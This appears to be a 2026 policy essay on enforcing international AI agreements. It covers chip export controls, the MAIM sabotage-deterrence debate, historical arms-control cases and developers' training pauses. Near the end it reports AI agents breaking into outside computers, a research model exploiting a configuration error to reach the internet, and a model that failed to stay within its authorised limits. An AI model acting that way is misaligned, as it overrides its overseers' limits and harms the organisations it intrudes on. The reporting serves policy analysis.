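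Inspectors had found the violation early, but governments delayed because they disagreed about how to respond and feared the consequences of acting. A violation of an AI agreement could be even harder to punish through the UN Security Council, because the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can each veto a resolution against itself.

### The means available for AI

Governments already have several ways to penalise a company or a state over AI. The timings below are rough judgements.

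| Means | Who can use it | How fast | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines and market bans | Domestic regulators, and foreign ones where the company sells | Months or years | The company pays and carries on, or leaves the market |
| Withholding chips | The United States, with Taiwan and the Netherlands | Days to order, months or more to have an effect | Smuggling, retaliation, faster growth of rival chip makers |
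| Economic sanctions | Large economies, preferably together | Days or weeks to announce, often years to work | Retaliation and costs at home |
| Sabotage | States with capable cyber forces or spies | Long preparation, then hours | Repair, damage to bystanders, escalation |
| Military force | Major military powers | Hours or days after a decision | War, possibly nuclear |

Fines work best against a company that wants to keep selling in the regulator's market. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of turnover, which would hurt most companies but have no effect on a secret military project. The White House Accord sets no penalty.

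Withholding chips limits what a violator can do later, but it doesn't switch off the chips the violator already has. A state with enough of them can therefore finish the training run that prompted the penalty. Sabotage and force can interrupt that run, but at far greater risk.

A threat also deters only those who know about it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit in advance to responses such as sanctions if a foreign state steals an AI model or attacks American AI infrastructure. Officials would have a detailed, mostly secret plan, and the public version would be short and deliberately less specific.

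### Chip controls as a test of enforcement

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls are the best available evidence of how a government enforces limits on AI when enforcement costs its own companies money, although they are not a treaty.

In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Licensing records published in November 2026 show that by 11 May the Commerce Department, which was supposed to restrict such sales, had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. Tencent's share was 150,000 and Alibaba's was 75,000, Lau and colleagues report, and the Pentagon now classes both firms as Chinese military companies. For comparison, Epoch AI had attributed about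 1.1 million frontier AI chips to China. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, so the licences had not yet added to China's computing power, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

American officials suspected Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which it denies. The case took much longer than its eventual penalty required.

- In 2024 the Commerce Department opened an inquiry.
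- In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on an internal "no-sell" list, as The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* recounts.
- Late in 2025 the case went to the Justice Department. According to the New York Times, this followed a call from Nvidia's lawyers to the Commerce agents. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.
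- On 29 October 2026 the Times reported that US intelligence officials considered a former Megaspeed executive a Chinese intelligence asset, an accusation that China calls groundless.
- On 23 November the department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its *Entity List*, a trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a licence to sell them controlled technology, and officials will probably refuse it.

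The government listed Megaspeed 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it, but less than four weeks after the story broke. Publicity seems to have mattered more than any new evidence of smuggling, though outsiders cannot see the whole file. The government may have had good reasons to wait, since proving that chips passed through shell companies takes time, and blacklisting a suspect can warn it to destroy records. But the same department can act quickly when it wants to, as it had when it ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 three days after the model's release.

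The United States had also held off listing DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The department had listed 80 organisations in one day in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*, but after October 2025 it added none until Megaspeed.

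Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, pointed out that Megaspeed's listing omitted the usual footnote covering chips made abroad with American technology. Because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan, he thought the listing would have almost no effect on them. The department's export-control bureau rejects that reading in Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. The footnote therefore probably matters mostly for less powerful chips.

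Political pressure came from both directions. Huang had resigned in November, and President Trump urged Nvidia's board to take him back while the investigation of Megaspeed was still open. Trump had called Huang's return critical to American economic security, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. The board reinstated Huang a few hours before the Commerce Department announced the listing. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions, but nobody has established that they did. On the other side, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce for the delay, and Republican Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would have forced a decision on Megaspeed within 30 days.

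The department was also slow to stop Chinese companies renting restricted chips abroad. Its interim rule of 16 November 2026 came four years after the controls began. The rule requires a licence for chips bound for five countries, including Singapore, but exempts American companies and their subsidiaries, so Google or Microsoft can still equip data centres there. The exemption protects American business and makes the rule easier to administer, but inspectors will depend on those companies to know their customers.

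Congress may take some of these choices away from the department. In early December, members of both parties wanted to add language from several chip bills to the annual defence bill, and both House leaders had voiced support for including chip restrictions. The AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. The Chip Security Act would require ways to check where exported chips are. A permanent ban would be harder for a company to lobby away than a licensing policy, but it would also be harder to trade for Chinese restraint in a later agreement.

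### Threatening to disable a rival's project

A government that does not trust licences and sanctions may threaten to stop a rival's AI project itself. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang proposed turning such threats into a system of deterrence called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM. They expect a superpower to sabotage a rival's AI project if it sees that the project is about to give the rival overwhelming power, and they want states to agree on how this would work before a crisis.

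Each state would announce which kinds of AI project it considered intolerable and watch for them. If a rival started one, the state would begin with a small step, such as secretly sabotaging a training run, and then move up an "escalation ladder" to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally threats against other targets. The main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy. MAIM relies on the threat of making the project fail, which gives the rival less reason to start it, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack.

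Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that a state can see its rival's progress. A project could be underground or spread over many sites, and even if a state found it, it might not be able to tell how dangerous the AI had become. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that frontier projects need huge data centres that give off a lot of heat, and that lax security at most laboratories makes them easy to spy on. This is a good answer to the problem of finding the data centres, but it is much harder to find out whether the chips inside are doing autonomous research.

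MAIM is also supposed to produce better information, because a state could threaten sabotage to obtain inspections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it could only see after the inspectors arrived.

The red line may be unclear, because AI takes over research gradually and a rival can advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. But a blackout is obvious, while a government might argue for months about whether a laboratory's research had become fully autonomous.

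**Would sabotage work in time?** MIRI's essay cites views that a recursion could move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond, though Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years. Even with that much time, sabotage may only delay the project, since engineers can restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy. Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI's essay describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both programmes continued more slowly.

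A delay can still be valuable. In Gan's model, where the last three months bring half the progress, sabotage that delayed the leader by three months would let a rival three months behind catch up, which might prevent domination. The delay would do much less to stop AI from escaping human control unless the countries used the extra time to make the technology safer, because both would still develop it. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might continue its project, but argue that protecting it would use up resources and reveal the state's intentions.

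**Could sabotage start a war?** China might hesitate to attack an American data centre, since the US nuclear policy of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney think this makes the threat of such an attack less believable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learn to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes will remain.

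Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, warned that a state might also attack too early because of bad intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries this risk, with or without MAIM, and that a known escalation ladder gives both sides time to back down. They are right that states would be tempted to attack even without MAIM. But governments that prepare and publicly defend such attacks may become more willing to carry them out, particularly if they expect a war to be less harmful than losing the race.

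The expected loss may be exaggerated. James Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that advanced AI is unlikely to let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike or block its missiles. If so, the follower could survive losing the race and would have less reason to risk a war. Mueller adds that leaders will act on what they believe, which may differ from Fearon's assessment.

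Other proposals would reduce the temptation to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient, because an attacker who expects a project to recover quickly has less to gain. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. These approaches conflict with MAIM, which depends on each side's projects remaining vulnerable.

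### Penalties agreed in advance

States can remove part of the uncertainty by specifying the response to a violation in an agreement. MIRI's essay recommends moving the red line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can observe both more easily than autonomous research, and an earlier line leaves more time to respond. However, it also blocks or delays useful AI.

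MIRI later drafted an international agreement along these lines. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, ban research that brings superintelligence closer, and track AI chips. The draft also allows members to take protective action against dangerous projects. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had gone further in 2023, writing that members of such an agreement should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Under MAIM, each government decides for itself when its rival has gone too far, whereas a treaty can settle the limit, the evidence required and the permitted responses beforehand.

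A penalty fixed in advance can be mild. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans sales of certain chemicals to countries that stay outside it, so nobody has to organise a new coalition against each one. An AI agreement could similarly stop chip deliveries to any member that refused an inspection, and resume them once inspectors had visited. Several imperfect checks together produce many false alarms, so the first automatic penalty should be easy for governments to reverse.

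The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a stronger mechanism called *snapback*. Any of the main parties could report a serious violation to the Security Council, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution and so restore the sanctions, but none could use its veto to block their return.

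Iran exceeded the limit on its stock of enriched uranium in July 2019, a year after the United States had abandoned the agreement. Britain, France and Germany did not trigger snapback until more than six years later, on 28 August 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The sanctions returned automatically 30 days later, as designed, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

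## How long protection took for earlier dangerous technologies

Governments had been trying to control nuclear weapons for almost 70 years when they reached the Iran agreement in 2015. Some other dangerous technologies came under control much sooner. But biological weapons still have no inspectors, more than a century after their first use in modern war.

The periods in the table start at a technology's first use as a weapon or, for ozone-depleting chemicals, at the first clear evidence of damage. Verification means a check that does not rely on a party's word.

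| Technology | Discovery | First use or harm | First agreement | Working verification | Harm to agreement | Harm to verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: spread to new countries | 1938 | 1945 | 1968 | 1997, for hidden sites | 23 years | 52 years |
| Nuclear weapons: American and Soviet missiles | 1938 | 1945 | 1972 | 1972 | 27 years | 27 years |
| Chemical weapons | 1774 (chlorine) | 1915 | 1899 | 1997 | Agreement came 16 years earlier | 82 years |
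| Biological weapons | 1876 (anthrax bacterium) | 1915 | 1925 | None | 10 years | 111 years so far |
| Recombinant DNA | 1972 | None known | 1974 | 1976, in part | Agreement came first | Checks came first |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1928 | 1985 | 1987 | 1989 | 2 years | 4 years |
| Blinding lasers | 1960 (first laser) | None in battle before the ban | 1995 | None | Agreement came first | No checks |

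The starting point makes a large difference. Governments agreed to limit ozone-depleting chemicals two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer, but 13 years after the first scientific warning. Nuclear weapons have two rows because separate agreements dealt with their spread and with the superpowers' missiles. (A treaty of 1963 came earlier, but it restricted only where states could test their bombs.)

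### The Baruch Plan

In Rome in 1934, Enrico Fermi's group bombarded uranium with neutrons and split atoms without realising it. Segrè (1989) recalls in *The Discovery of Nuclear Fission* that almost five years passed before Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in December 1938. If the Rome group had understood its results, governments could have started work on a bomb well before the Second World War. As it was, the United States tested one in July 1945 and destroyed two Japanese cities with atomic bombs the next month.

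Proposals for controlling the bomb came quickly. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace them to 1944, when the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready. In June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the American government offered to give up its bombs under international control.

The offer grew out of a report Robert Oppenheimer and other advisers wrote for the State Department. They thought inspection alone would not be enough, so they wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own and run every activity that could help a country make a bomb. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so no country would have them all if the arrangement collapsed.

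Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations, added a provision that violators would be punished swiftly and that no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. The United States would eliminate its stockpile only once the authority could ensure that no other state could build a bomb (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

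Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban the bomb, destroy their stocks within three months, and only then consider how to check compliance. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

Each order left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium and its progress while the United States still had bombs. If the Americans then withdrew, they would keep both the bombs and the information. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would lose its bombs within months and have to trust that inspections would follow. An American plan of November 1945 had tried to reduce the risk by exchanging information in stages, starting with basic science. But the last stage would still have been dangerous, because a few hidden bombs matter a great deal once the other side has none.

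On 31 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could veto the proposals in the Security Council, so they had no realistic chance of being adopted.

A better sequence would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan, because Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies in November 1946, weeks after a scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. But those bodies would have belonged to the Security Council system, where Stalin had a veto. Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

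The United States was not ready to give up much either. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, American leaders refused to surrender the bomb without adequate controls while they believed that Soviet troops threatened Europe. Many also thought they had plenty of time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, believed the Soviet Union lacked both good uranium and the industry to use it. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most American planners. The number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

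### Inspectors who missed Iraq's programme

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and keep it from military use, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *International Atomic Energy Agency*. The agency inspects plants that belong to others, a much less ambitious role than that of the authority Baruch proposed, which would have owned the dangerous plants.

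The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It let five countries keep their bombs in return for a promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised not to build any and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material.

While drafting the standard inspection agreement, governments rejected a proposal to limit inspectors to the material a country had declared. The IAEA was therefore allowed to look for hidden material from the start, but for the next 20 years its inspectors mostly checked declared material at declared sites, and they assessed each site separately.

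In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had built a secret nuclear weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear programme. According to the IAEA, uncovering and dismantling the secret programme took six years, more than 1,000 inspections at over 200 sites, and hundreds of interviews. Iraq had just lost a war, and the Security Council had given the inspectors powers they have almost nowhere else, but they still could not remove the knowledge Iraqi scientists had gained.

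The IAEA's board then confirmed that inspectors had the right and the duty to look for undeclared material. Inspectors began to study a country's nuclear activities as a whole, and in 1992 they found that North Korea's declaration was false. They could not stop the country leaving the treaty later. In May 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places in countries that choose to accept it.

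Nuclear weapons have spread less than this history might suggest. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason. Sandberg thinks political pressure has limited their spread more than legal restrictions have, and the materials for a bomb are also hard to make.

### What satellites could count

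The superpowers limited their missiles only after each could count the other's without the other's permission. The American CORONA programme flew its first successful spy satellite mission in August 1960. The early satellites took photographs for about a day and dropped the film to Earth in a capsule, and analysts in Washington might wait several more days to see it. CORONA could find large objects anywhere in the Soviet Union, and from 1963 a second type of satellite, GAMBIT, photographed selected sites in detail.

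By 1968, American analysts could report that the Soviet Union had established no new intercontinental missile complexes in the past year. *Arms control and satellites*, in The Space Review, explains that they were confident because CORONA satellites would have photographed any new ones.

The Interim Agreement of May 1972 relied on this ability. It barred both countries from starting to build new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, according to the text reproduced in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021). The United States had 1,054 and the Soviet Union an estimated 1,618, including some under construction. Launchers on submarines could rise to 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, but only if each side dismantled older launchers in exchange.

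The two countries agreed to check compliance by "national technical means", a euphemism for spy satellites and other intelligence equipment. Each promised not to interfere with the other's equipment or use concealment to defeat it. Neither had to admit foreign inspectors.

Satellites also influenced what the agreement left out. Analysts could count silos in satellite images because silos are large and stay in one place, but they could not tell how many warheads a missile carried. American officials considered a ban on testing missiles with several warheads. Such missiles released several objects in space, but so did American spy satellites when they dropped film capsules, and officials could not find a definition that reliably separated the two. The agreement did not limit warheads, and both countries later added thousands. It did not cover mobile missiles either, although the United States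 had wanted to ban them because they were hard to verify.

The United States built these satellites to spy on the Soviet Union, before there was any agreement to check. The talks then helped secure funding for better ones. In 1969 Nixon's government cancelled HEXAGON, the next large satellite, to save money, but reversed the decision partly because intelligence officials showed that the American negotiating proposals depended on its photographs. Verification of AI might develop similarly if governments first build tools such as chip registers to enforce export controls. But a photograph of a data centre, unlike one of a missile silo, can rarely reveal a violation by itself.

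### Agreements without inspectors

In 1899 several countries promised at The Hague not to use projectiles whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. In April 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres, in Belgium, and the other major armies soon used gas too. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but states could still make and store them. Iraq, which had joined the protocol, used gas against Iran in the 1980s.

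The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. It banned possession and set up an organisation with its own inspectors, which Sandberg considers fairly effective. Syria nevertheless used chemical weapons after joining in 2013.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect three years later. Its members promised never to make or keep biological weapons, but they appointed no inspectors. A country that suspected another of breaking the treaty could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. President Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. The United States therefore gave up little by signing, even though it could not tell whether others complied.

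The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. The whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a violation, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible.

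Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect. In 1994 the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site.

Governments later spent six years drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would probably miss cheating but might expose the secrets of drug companies and defensive laboratories. Coe and Vaynman use this difficulty to explain why arms control is rare. The convention has still done some good. Sandberg thinks the strong taboo against biological weapons has limited their spread, although it had the least effect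 on the Soviet Union, which had the largest programme.

### Three cases of early restraint

In 1972 American scientists first joined DNA from different organisms in a test tube, producing *recombinant DNA*. Two years later the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting genes from tumour viruses. No law required the pause, but as far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

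In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with graded precautions. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be. For some work, scientists would use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued similar guidelines in June 1976 and required local committees to oversee the work. It relaxed the rules within a few years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

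The pause was easy to organise because few laboratories could do these experiments, and the scientists knew one another and relied on the same funders. But the guidelines applied only to federally funded work, and the organisers at Asilomar had left biological warfare off the agenda. Asilomar restrained researchers who wanted to avoid an accident, but it did not stop Soviet weapons scientists from setting out in the same decade to use the new genetic methods to make germs harder to treat.

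The blinding laser ban of October 1995 was easy for a different reason, since armies have many other ways to disable a soldier and so gave up little. States adopted it when production seemed imminent, and it took effect on 30 July 1998. The ban has no inspectors and is narrow. Sandberg notes that weapons that dazzle people or blind sensors may partly get round it.

Protection from ozone-depleting chemicals took longer. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which set the first international limits on CFCs, in September 1987, before researchers had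 firmly established that CFCs caused the hole.

The first version of the Montreal Protocol required countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Governments tightened it repeatedly as substitutes improved. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to support limits and expected to sell the replacements. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that didn't join, and rich members later paid poor ones to switch.

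Scientists can detect large violations from far away by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

Even the successful Montreal Protocol of 1987 left people exposed for a long time, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover in about 2066, nearly 80 years after the agreement.

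### Where AI fits

Five features help explain why protection came faster in some cases than in others. The ratings are rough and describe each technology around the time of its main agreement.

| Technology | Few actors | Visible activity | Substitutes | Low military value | Shared shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Silos and tests, but not warheads | No | No | Yes |
| Chemical weapons | No | Partly | Yes | Fairly low | Yes |
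| Biological weapons | Yes | No | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Mostly, through published research | Safer methods | It seemed so | No |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Yes | Yes | Nearly ready | Yes | Yes |
| Blinding lasers | Yes | Only in use | Yes | Yes | No |
| Frontier AI | Yes, but rivals copy quickly | Data centres, but not what they compute | For some uses | No | Not yet |

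Low military value is the clearest difference between the quick cases and the slow ones. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The 1972 missile limits are not a counterexample, because the United States and the Soviet Union each kept more than a thousand launchers and could go on improving their missiles. AI may be even harder to restrict than nuclear weapons. As Zaidi and Dafoe point out, a country that can retaliate after any nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, while nobody can yet see a point at which more capable AI would stop being useful.

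AI should be easier to govern in one respect, since only a few companies can train frontier models. But those companies are private, whereas governments owned the early nuclear programmes, and rivals can copy an advance within months, as DeepSeek did. Even the recombinant DNA guidelines came four years after the first experiment.

How visible AI is to inspectors depends on what they need to see. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are often identical, so inspectors would have to see both military and commercial secrets. Biological weapons have the same problem, because the tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful, if governments give inspectors enough access. Data centres are at least as easy to find as missile silos, so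 an agreement about their size would be much easier to check than one about what they may compute.

For many ordinary uses of AI, companies can choose a narrower or less autonomous system instead. A government that wants to do research faster than its rival has no obvious alternative, so it is more likely to resist limits.

A shared shock seems to help with some steps more than others. Hiroshima made it possible for the American government to propose international ownership of nuclear plants within ten months, but no agreement followed. The bans on blinding lasers and biological weapons came without any comparable disaster. AI has caused frightening incidents, but the American and Chinese governments have not yet treated one as a reason to limit their own countries' models.

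On most of these features, an agreement to limit frontier AI looks more like the nuclear and biological cases than the quick ones. But Zaidi and Dafoe see some advantages over 1946, because the great powers now know more about each other and their interests conflict less completely.

Narrower agreements could also be reached faster. A promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions is more like the blinding laser ban, since most governments would give up little by making it, though it would be just as hard to verify. Common safety rules among a few AI companies resemble Asilomar, and would be just as weak against anyone unwilling to be careful.

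Emery-Xu and colleagues think the only multilateral approach with a strong precedent is to stop a technology from spreading and agree on how to use it, as states did with nuclear weapons. They warn that this approach might work less well for AI. It would also leave the leading countries free to build more capable systems, so it would do little to reduce the danger of losing control of those systems. They suggest reconsidering an international monopoly, the idea behind Oppenheimer's report. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than national limits, but countries might have to give up some sovereignty.

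### How much six cases can prove

Six cases are too few to establish which features matter. Even if each of the five features were a simple yes or no, they could combine in 32 ways, most of which would have no example. The cases also influenced one another. The missile and biological agreements, for instance, both date from 1972, when relations between Washington and Moscow were unusually good. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the Baruch episode as a single observation that one large shock might have changed, and look for lessons more in how officials made decisions than in the outcome.

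Other examples, such as leaded petrol, fit the pattern badly. Few companies made the lead additive, anybody could test fuel for it, and engineers knew of alternatives. Five workers died in 1924 at an American refinery that was making the additive, yet drivers in Algeria could still buy leaded petrol in 2021. If leaded petrol had been one of the six cases, the quick ones would look less typical of civilian technologies.

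The record also leaves out many near misses, because the people responsible often hide them. The Soviet government concealed the cause of the Sverdlovsk deaths for 13 years. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were coming, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The public learned of this only after the Cold War. Successful restraint is also hard to count, since there is no event to record when an agreement prevents a disaster.

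The world's survival also doesn't show that late protection was good enough. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war had been 1% in every year since 1945. The world would have had about a 76% chance of getting through the 27 years before the first missile limits, and about a 44% chance of getting through all 81 years to 2026. Its survival is therefore compatible with a risk that high, and at the same rate a nuclear war would be more likely than not in the next 81 years.

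## Slowing the dangerous side: pauses, waiting periods and thresholds

People can also shorten an exposure window by delaying the dangerous capability, as biologists did in 1974 when they postponed the riskiest DNA experiments. AI developers find this harder because several are working towards the same capabilities, only months apart. A developer that slows down alone can delay a capability only until a rival catches up.

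### How much time a lead can buy

Suppose a developer has a six-month lead, meaning its nearest follower would need six months to reach its present capability. If the leader slows to half the follower's speed, the lead shrinks by half a month each month and is gone after twelve months. In general, the lead lasts L/(1 − s) months, where L is its original length in months and s is the leader's speed as a fraction of the follower's.

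In those twelve months the leader makes six months' progress, so the most advanced AI is six months behind where it would have been. If the leader had stopped completely, the follower would have caught up after six months, and the delay would have been the same. A leader acting alone can't delay the most advanced AI by more than its lead, whether it stops or slows down. Slowing down gives safety researchers slightly better models to study in the meantime.

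The leader can gain more time if its slowdown also slows the follower. In the table, the leader has a six-month lead and works at half speed.

| What the follower does | Follower's speed | Time until the lead is gone | Delay to the frontier by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on its own work and carries on | 100% | 12 months | 6 months |
| Gets half its progress by copying the leader | 75% | 24 months | 12 months |
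| Does its own work but slows by a quarter | 75% | 24 months | 12 months |
| Copies everything, or also slows by half | 50% | The lead remains | 6 months for every year |

In the second row, half of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader and slows when the leader does, while the other half continues at full speed. A real follower would slow down later, because it could keep copying what the leader had already released. Nobody has measured how much of any developer's progress comes from copying.

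According to Amodei, the gap between leading American AI companies is usually a few months at most, and their lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds six to twelve months. An American company with a three-month lead can therefore delay the frontier by about three months. If all the American companies slowed to half speed and China kept its current pace, the American lead would last one to two years and the frontier would be delayed by six to twelve months.

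In his September essay, Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. American companies lead by less than a year, so they could not gain that much time by giving up their lead unless Chinese developers also slowed down. If half of China's progress came from copying, the delay would be one to two years, but it would still use up the American lead. Amodei wants to keep that lead, so his plan also depends on export controls and on preventing the theft of finished models.

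### What developers delayed in 2026

During the summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' computers and took other actions that nobody had authorised. OpenAI responded by slowing some of its work.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that the pause covered models intended for release, and that OpenAI used it to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

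In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. AP also linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after stopping. OpenAI now bars internet access during frontier model training. The public learned of the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

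OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time to protect the model from theft and improve its *alignment*, which means getting it to behave as people intend. Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, according to an AP report published by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

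Anthropic also now waits 14 days before it lets a newly trained frontier model help with research into more capable successors, though research on safety, security and alignment is exempt. It has put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on the announcement, adds that Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that the delay had probably used up a significant part of the company's lead of several months.

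Companies continued to release new models. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan blog post from Freedom Bunker, reports that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

### What Amodei wants

In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking developers for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Amodei thought then that a pause made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the time. AI models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do both, and he thinks researchers can learn a lot by examining them.

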